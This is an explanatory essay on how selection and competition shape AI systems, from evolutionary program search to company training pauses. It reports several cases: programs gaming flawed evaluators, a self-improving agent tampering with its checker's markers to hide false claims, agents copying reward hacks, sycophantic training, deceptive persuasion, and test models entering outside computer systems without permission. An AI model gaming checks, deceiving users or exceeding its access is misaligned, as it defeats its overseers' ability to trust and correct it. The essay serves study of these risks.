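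*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a much simpler process, in which a single script keeps one champion program instead of a varied population. The paper reports that the script broke ten circle-packing records for $28, with a separate program to verify the results. So competition can produce discoveries without a large or diverse population, at least when the score is reliable.

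### When the evaluator has a gap

Georgiev and colleagues saw programs exploit faults in the evaluators that scored them, and called this a "cheating phenomenon". Suppose a curve must stay above zero everywhere, but the evaluator checks it at only 1,000 points. A program can then raise its score by letting the curve dip below zero between those points.

Oved and colleagues found a more extreme case in a test of scheduling. Each program had to arrange 100 database transactions so that a computer would finish them as soon as possible. Its score was

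1,000,000 ÷ (1 + time to finish).

The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all 100 appeared. EvoX's best program scheduled every transaction, finished in 227 units of time and scored about 4,386. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one transaction, finished in 46 units and scored 21,277, about four times the previous record.

Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this trick. Picking one run at random would give a 5% chance of getting a cheating program. Picking ten and keeping the highest scorer would raise that chance to 44%, and keeping the best of all 40 would make it certain. This is best-of-n applied to whole runs instead of single outputs. The extra runs that helped EvoX find a better way to send data also helped AdaEvolve find the gap in the evaluator.

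The OpenEvolve system found a less obvious version. Its best program dropped about 45 of the 100 transactions in one test and completed the other two tests as intended. The program's score of 4,973 was only slightly above EvoX's, so a researcher could easily have mistaken it for a modest improvement.

Separate, hidden tests can reveal some of these errors. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the best programs from a set of competitive programming tasks on private tests. For two of the four systems, gains in public scores did not carry over to the private tests on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's improvements raised its private rating by 1,606 points, while another system, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 points even though its public score had risen.

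These mistakes did little harm. The programs ran on a researcher's computer, anyone could read the code, and a one-line check would have caught the missing transactions. An evaluator for "gives good medical advice" would be much harder to repair, because nobody could list everything it should check.

### Stepping stones and the search for novelty

A score can mislead a search even when no program cheats. For example, a robot in a maze might earn points for getting closer to the exit. If a dead end runs right beside the exit, the robot will go into it and stay there, because leaving would lower its score.

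Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed novelty search, which in their maze experiments rewarded robots for reaching places that earlier robots had not, whether or not those places were near the exit. This method solved a hard maze in nearly every run, while rewarding closeness to the exit usually failed. Limiting how hard a system pursues a proxy can therefore sometimes help it find what people want, which complicates the claim that limits must reduce discoveries. The experimenters still needed a reliable way to tell when a robot had reached the exit.

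*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines a score with some of this freedom. It began with one coding agent, meaning a language model together with the program that gives it tools and instructions. The agent rewrote its own program to create a new agent, which the researchers tested on coding tasks. They archived every agent that could still edit code, including weak ones. Agents with high scores and few descendants were more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive had some chance.

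After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on the SWE-bench benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run, the share solved on another benchmark, Polyglot, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model did not change, so the gains came from better tools and working methods, such as making several attempts and choosing the best.

Most of this improvement seems to be real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the original agent, although the process had not used that benchmark to select it. It also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent.

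Two agents in the winning line scored worse than their parents, so a process that deleted every such agent would have ended that line. Zhang and colleagues also tried the method without an archive, and it improved less. But that version always built on the latest agent, even after a bad change, so the comparison does not show that a varied archive is better than returning to the best agent so far. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that extends the idea by rating an agent on the success of all its descendants.

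The Darwin Gödel Machine also gamed a score. In a preliminary safety experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked it to reduce false claims by its agents, such as saying they had run a tool when they had not. One agent scored highly without solving the problem. It interfered with the markers that the checker used to detect false claims, so the checker missed them.

The researchers could trace the change because they kept a record of every agent's ancestors. They also ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and did not let them alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents. These restrictions limited what the agents could do without weakening the search for better coding tools.

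### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used an audience's preferences in place of an evaluator. They trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for customers, votes and attention. For each product, political candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by another language model, read both messages and each picked one. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the winner. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

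The researchers told the models to stay truthful. They then tested the models on new products, candidates and stories, and used a stronger language model to look for harmful content. The table gives the results for the second version of the training. Before training, a model competing with itself would win half the time.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
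| **Sales:** contests won | 50% | 50.5% | 50% | 55.9% |
| Misrepresented products | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Elections:** contests won | 50% | 53.0% | 50% | 54.9% |
| Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| **Social media:** contests won | 50% | 57.5% | 50% | 52.4% |
| Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraged harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

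Harm increased in nine of the ten comparisons. One trained model described a smartwatch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

The changes were smaller than they may sound. El and Zou's headline 188.6% rise in disinformation was in Qwen's social media posts, and amounted to about three more posts containing disinformation in every hundred. Their summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in misrepresentation, but these figures come from different versions of the training. In the version with the 6.3% gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of messages.

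By contrast, Llama's social media posts gained more engagement with less disinformation, so winning attention does not always require more deception. In Qwen's sales messages, misrepresentation increased with almost no gain in sales, so deception did not reliably help.

The audience could not check the sellers' claims because it saw two sales messages but never received the product. When El and Zou showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, participants chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This confirms that the training made the messages more persuasive, but the participants did not receive the products either. An experiment in which buyers discovered the truth and remembered who had misled them might favour honest sellers.

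The selection was also mild, because each contest had only two messages and training went through the data once. The experiment does not show what longer or stronger selection would do. The harm might keep growing, or it might level off once the audience became suspicious.

### Selecting models by alignment tests

A company could respond by selecting models for good behaviour instead of popularity. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) examined what might happen if it did, using a simulation with no actual language models.

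Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs". Every belief has a true value, which measures how much good or harm it does, and an alignment signal, which measures how good it looks on a test. A belief is deceptive if it looks good but does harm. The tester sees only the signals, and models with better average signals are more likely to leave copies in the next generation.

The result depends mainly on ρ, the correlation between signal and value. If both follow normal distributions centred on zero, the share of beliefs that are deceptive before any selection is

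1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

Half of all beliefs have a positive signal. If selection removed every other belief and changed nothing else, the deceptive share would therefore double:

| Correlation between signal and value | Deceptive beliefs at the start | After removing all negative signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

So even a fairly good test could leave one in five beliefs harmful while all of them look safe. Selection in Eicher's simulation was less thorough. With no correlation, deceptive beliefs made up about 35% of the final population.

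A tester who saw only the test scores could not have told these populations apart. The average final score stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43 at every level of correlation, while average true value ranged from about −0.03 with a useless test to 0.40 with a perfect one.

Stronger selection mostly made the population settle sooner and had little effect on its final value. When Eicher added mutation, which replaces some of a model's beliefs with new ones, stronger selection produced models that were better at passing the test but no better for the world. Under the strongest selection, the final test score was 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it. Among populations with mutation, however, true value was slightly worse under strong selection (−0.083) than under weak selection (−0.058).

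Eicher then tried several remedies. Updating the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when used alone. Gradually improving the test's correlation with true value reduced deception but also lowered test scores. Combining both remedies with mutation worked best, even though mutation was harmful when the test stayed fixed. The combination raised true value by 0.122 and cut the deceptive share by 8.7 percentage points, while test scores stayed about the same.

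The simulation leaves out interactions between beliefs, and its models cannot recognise a test and change their behaviour. Eicher also did not test the remedies in pairs, so the results do not show whether the best combination needed all three parts. The simulation is most useful for showing that selecting for apparent safety can preserve hidden faults even when no model intends to deceive.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

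Bad behaviour can also spread while every agent survives and no model changes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which AI agents worked on programming problems and could read one another's solutions. One test for each problem contained a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to cheat and let them report a task as impossible. An agent could still pass by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned its wrong answer.

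Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before any agent had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced this increase to a statement in the team instructions that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When single agents were given the same statement, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 team members cheated.

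A teammate's success had a much larger effect. After agents saw a cheat that the system had marked as accepted, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. In an older model, GPT-4.1, a single example raised the rate from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may not hold more generally.

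Although an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then read them still cheated. These agents could see from the record that the method was forbidden, but they could also see how to do it. Announcing that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Warnings from an honest teammate worked well if they came before the system had marked the cheat as accepted. After these early warnings, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the cheat was marked as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends hidden tests that code must pass before the system accepts it.

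Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated. In networks without warnings, the share of other agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

The habit did not necessarily last. All 3,055 agents followed the rules when the networks moved on to a second problem. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, against 32% of agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only written notes from the first, the figures were 39% and 32%. Much of the effect seems to depend on what an agent can still read, and a developer may be able to remove that part by clearing the record.

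These experiments test imitation rather than selection, because cheating agents did not leave more copies of themselves and honest agents did not disappear. A company that trained its next model on the accepted work would add selection and might make the habit of cheating permanent, but Vaid did not test this. The problems were also unusually discouraging for honest agents, since no honest solution could pass.

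### Separate agents and a shared resource

Agents can make one another worse off without cheating or copying. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares two arrangements in which several people needed the same limited resource, such as computing time or clinic appointments. Either a single agent acted for everyone, or each person had a separate agent and the agents could message one another.

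The single agent usually did better. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

| Task | Separate agents | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget (share of the best possible value) | 30% | 64% |
| Merging code before a deadline (share of the best possible value) | 81% | 92% |
| Booking urgent patients, with details spread over several calls (success rate) | 70% | 85% |

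In a fourth task, which involved shared food orders and travel bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often.

The causes were often mundane. In the budget task, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the food and travel task, agents nearly always sent the relevant request to whichever agent was about to place the order, but the request arrived in time in only about half to two-thirds of cases. OpenAI and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission between four and seven times per trial on average, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Trials with this interference usually produced more total value, so scoring agents on the group's output would have rewarded it.

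Separate agents could do better with different instructions or a leader. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told the separate agents not to put urgent patients off with alternatives, to act on information from relatives, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, their success rate with Opus 5 rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. In the budget task, adding a leader instructed to create as much value as possible let teams of four and eight beat the single agent, though teams of sixteen still did worse.

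This experiment tests strategic interaction and coordination without any selection. No agent lost users for doing badly or passed on a successful method to a later generation. The single agent could also read everyone's requests at once, which a central planner can rarely do. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether competition between companies would improve AI agents. They do show that agents can serve their own users reasonably well and still produce a poor result for the group.

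### Who selects and who bears the harm

The experiments differ in who does the selecting and in who suffers if the signal is wrong:

| Experiment | Who or what selects | Signal | Who bears the harm | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve and its successors | An evaluator that researchers wrote | Program's score | Mainly whoever wanted the solution | Selection |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding tests | Tasks solved | The agent's developers and users | Selection over many generations |
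| El and Zou | Simulated audience | Preferred message | Customers, voters and the public | Selection of outputs in training |
| Eicher | Alignment tests | Apparent good behaviour | The public | Selection in an abstract simulation |
| Vaid | No one removes agents, but a check labels their work | "Accepted" label | Whoever relies on the code | Imitation |
| Paliskara and colleagues | No one | Each user's request | Other users | Strategic interaction |

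Selection worked best when the person choosing would soon discover a mistake. Anyone who installed AdaEvolve's winning scheduler would immediately notice 99 missing transactions. A customer who buys the wrong case also bears the harm, but learns about it only after choosing, and a voter may never learn that a campaign message was false. The people choosing must therefore both suffer from bad choices and be able to trace the harm to its source and choose differently next time.

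Even an accurate signal may not help when the harm falls on somebody else. A social media company can measure engagement perfectly and still have little reason to count the people a false post misleads. A better evaluator would fix the scheduling test, but the social media company would also need a reason to use one.

None of these experiments directly tests Hendrycks's prediction of selfish AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest, since its agents produced modified descendants, but researchers controlled the archive and decided what counted as success. A direct test would require agents to earn the resources for their own copies, over many generations, in an environment where people found it hard to remove them. Such an experiment would need strict containment, because if it succeeded, it would produce a population of agents that had become good at spreading.

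## What deployed systems and company decisions show

Users of a commercial chatbot take part in selection when they rate its answers, because the company can train its next version on the ratings. In April 2025, such training contributed to a worse version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In 2026, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic went further by delaying some of their training before the models were finished.

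### The GPT-4o update

The April update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people at the expense of honest advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

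An invented example shows how this can happen even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose training scores two answers to someone with a bad business plan:

| Answer | Main signal | User rating | Total if ratings count for 10% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | **0.77** | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | **0.72** |

The flattering answer wins once ratings count for more than a third of the total. Two changes that each add 20 percentage points to the weight of ratings could therefore look harmless on their own, but making both could cause the flattering answer to win.

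OpenAI's checks before launch did not catch the problem. Its standard behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage patterns with those of people using the old model. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

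The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. If people give flattery a thumbs-up during training, they will probably do so in a trial too.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and satisfied users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

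The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst of the behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Bad selection and quick correction

The episode supports the fear that selection by users can favour the wrong system. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user who is told that a business plan is brilliant may give a thumbs-up that day and lose money on the plan a year later. The simulated audiences in *Moloch's Bargain* had a similar weakness, because they chose between messages without seeing the consequences.

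But this is stronger evidence against one way of counting users' preferences than against letting users choose. OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up about the problem, so public reaction also helped correct it. The company decided which ratings to collect, how much weight to give them and whether to release the model. It did not wait for customers to leave for a competitor, so nobody knows whether the market would have rejected the flattering version.

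The same facts support Wildavsky's case for learning by trial. OpenAI started to withdraw the update four days after it began the release, then changed its rules so that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch even if the numbers looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process, promised to take hands-on testing more seriously, and planned to let some volunteers try models early. OpenAI might not have made these changes so soon if it had held back the update because of the experts' doubts.

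OpenAI could correct the fault easily because it still had the old model and controlled every copy of the new one. If people had been able to download the new model, the company could not have taken it back. The fault also became obvious within days. A slightly less flattering model might have passed the same tests, attracted fewer complaints and stayed in use for months, so the episode is much less reassuring about subtle faults than about obvious ones.

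Restoring an earlier model does not undo what people did on the advice of its replacement. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if the update had led one in 100,000 of them to make a serious mistake, it would have affected 5,000 people. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* discusses the update alongside a *New York Times* article about people who spiralled after asking a chatbot questions. Those cases may not have come from the April version, but they show why some customers can suffer lasting harm from an error that the company can reverse.

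OpenAI also planned to let users choose between several default personalities. This could restore some of the variety that a single model lacks, although people who like flattery could then choose a more flattering personality.

### OpenAI's pauses and later rules

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that AI models under test had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. These failures made companies worry about unreleased models, including some that had not finished training.

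OpenAI learned about some risks through small trials. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work on difficult tasks for a long time. The model's persistence gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted, and it failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design new tests. This response was much like the GPT-4o correction, but far fewer people had been exposed.

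In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons for the pause, the company's own incident in July and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI used the time to strengthen the barriers around its research systems and monitor more of the models' activity.

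After the two weeks, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller ones. The smaller runs, like the small trials in the economic models, might not reveal dangers that appear only at full scale.

OpenAI reported high costs and delays to its research. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored. At that rate, a company with a fixed amount of computing power that monitored everything would use about a sixth of the total for monitoring (20 ÷ 120). But a monitor can also increase what a company achieves if it lets the company continue work that it would otherwise have to stop.

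Despite the August measures, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in late September after another containment failure, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Training restarted on October 1, and OpenAI decided to keep the models off the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that agents can still practise browsing on a stored copy of web material. OpenAI says training and most testing do not need the live internet. If so, this limit removes a dangerous option without giving up much useful practice.

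OpenAI set out broader rules in November. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The company also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) accepts that these requirements slow releases. Unlike a complete halt, they let the company continue working while it gathers evidence, but OpenAI still decides how much evidence is enough.

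### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that had made OpenAI pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had slowed some of its work after incidents involving its models. It paused some training environments to add monitoring, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and temporarily stopped work on new product features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

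In November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model, though no incident had prompted it. Amodei said that the company wanted to protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and improve its alignment. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Theft of the weights would be an irreversible failure, since the company could not ensure that a thief deleted every copy.

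Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using any new frontier-advancing model to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei sees this as a small step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors without human guidance. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities and risks, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI adds that METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself.

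The two measures would probably have very different effects on the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The figure is small partly because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its other research, so researchers can use any better methods they find in the meantime when the run begins.

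A waiting period can have a larger effect because it applies again each time a better model arrives. These are the group's median estimates if companies kept to such a rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
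| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Amodei wants a law requiring the longer wait. Lifland says this wait would help but is too short, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing to China. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first, and partly because he thinks it can be built safely.

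The two-to-three-day estimate measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrived, not what Anthropic's engineers did with the six weeks. If they used that time to prevent a theft, the benefit could be large despite the short delay. Even a much longer delay might be no better if they achieved little during it.

### Whether a safer model must be weaker

Amodei believes that a company can make AI both powerful and safe. OpenAI's results provide some support for this, since they show that greater capability does not always bring worse behaviour. In a test where models operate a computer, OpenAI reported misaligned outcomes 18.8% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4% with the stronger GPT-6 Astra.

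The two models differed in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any particular limit. OpenAI might have made Astra even stronger, or finished it sooner, if it had cared less about safety. A company's models can become safer and more capable every year while its managers still have to choose whether engineers work on monitoring or on new abilities.

Danger can also rise while the rate of bad behaviour falls. Astra's possible "Critical" hacking ability meant that one bad action could do more damage. If each misaligned outcome became ten times as harmful on average, expected harm would be about 1.8 times as high as before, despite the fall in the rate from 18.8% to 3.4%. The test rate alone cannot show whether expected harm rose.

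Safety and capability had improved together in one comparison, but the next release was less straightforward. A few weeks later, in late September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards, after its own researchers raised concerns. The company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

### Why companies resist slowing alone

Neither company stopped developing AI, and both had competitive reasons to continue. Anthropic once promised to halt scaling or deployment if its models approached certain dangerous abilities before it had adequate safeguards. It later dropped that promise, as PC Gamer reports. Anthropic argued in its new policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, quotes the passage.

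This is the reasoning of the race model, in which a firm that drops out still suffers from its rivals' accidents. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrated it with rough numbers. If Anthropic's leaders thought things had an 80% chance of going well if they built advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else did, then stopping alone would look like a bad bet.

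The calculation leaves out Anthropic's effect on other companies. If its progress makes them hurry, staying in the race may lower both percentages. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes this objection to Anthropic's "race to the top", in which it tries to lead in both technology and safety so that others copy its standards, though they may copy its speed more closely than its caution.

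Amodei has said that holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead. He wrote in his November essay that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay could therefore matter a good deal to a company's position even if it barely changes when the world reaches a dangerous level of AI.

Anthropic has called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, also wants predictable pacing that outsiders can check. He told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

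### Whether limits protect the leading firms

Critics suspect that companies ask for limits because they expect to benefit. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, only days after it reportedly filed to go public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is right about the danger of a commercial race, but that his moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

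Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects to the proposed laws as well. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that leading companies can afford many lawyers, so they could help write the rules and then keep others out. He also thinks Amodei says too little about who would restrain the regulator.

Rules with large fixed costs risk discouraging smaller companies from competing with larger ones. If the paperwork for a new model cost $50 million, it would take 0.5% of a $10 billion budget but half of a $100 million budget. A company with the smaller budget might never try to catch up, however good its ideas were.

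A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier narrows the gap between the leading company and its competitors, because the leader has to wait while the others can keep using their models to improve. A voluntary delay also burdens only the company that chooses it. Expensive licences are therefore much more open to the charge of protecting leading firms than Anthropic's six-week delay is.

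Anthropic could still gain a reputation for responsibility without giving up much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. Meanwhile, the company released new products on schedule. The post says the delay probably happened, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but that outsiders cannot judge how much the company gave up.

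Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but a major stock index was adding the company that day, so some funds had to buy its shares anyway. The rise therefore does not establish that investors saw the delay as cheap or even profitable.

The motives behind a limit don't determine whether it works. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the think tank the Institute for Progress, offers a way to judge the rules themselves. Fist, Khan and colleagues want rules to target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to avoid penalising cautious laboratories or concentrating power in a few firms. They are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks, and would prepare the means to slow down before deciding whether to do so.

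### What would have happened without the limits

No one can observe what would have happened in August 2026 without OpenAI's two-week pause. If nothing terrible happened during the pause, it may have prevented a disaster, or there may have been none to prevent. Suppose someone thinks the danger was as likely to be real as not and that, if real, it had a 2% chance of causing a disaster in two weeks without a pause. Seeing an identical company carry on without an accident would barely change this person's mind, because two weeks without a disaster were 98% likely even if the danger was real.

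Comparing the weeks before and after a pause can also mislead. Companies usually pause after something has gone wrong, and an unusually bad period is often followed by a better one whatever they do. OpenAI changed its security, monitoring and training around the time of its pause, so a later fall in bad behaviour could have several causes.

The benefits a company gives up are just as hard to see. In those six weeks, a delayed model might have led to a useful drug, or revealed a flaw that could be fixed to make the next model safer. It might also have done nothing important. Similarly, nobody knows whether OpenAI would have discovered its blind spot in the GPT-4o case with less damage by trusting its expert testers.

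Waiting for clearer evidence is also risky. Amodei warned in September that a group of AI agents as badly aligned as those in July's incident, but more capable, could have caused catastrophic damage. Researchers would have much better evidence of the danger after such a disaster, but it might come too late to use.

Companies could make future delays easier to judge by giving outside evaluators their planned dates and safety measurements in advance. Evaluators could then check whether work stopped and whether the safeguards improved. To estimate the effect of the limit itself, they would need to compare many projects, preferably with similar models trained under different rules in settings where a failure could do little harm.
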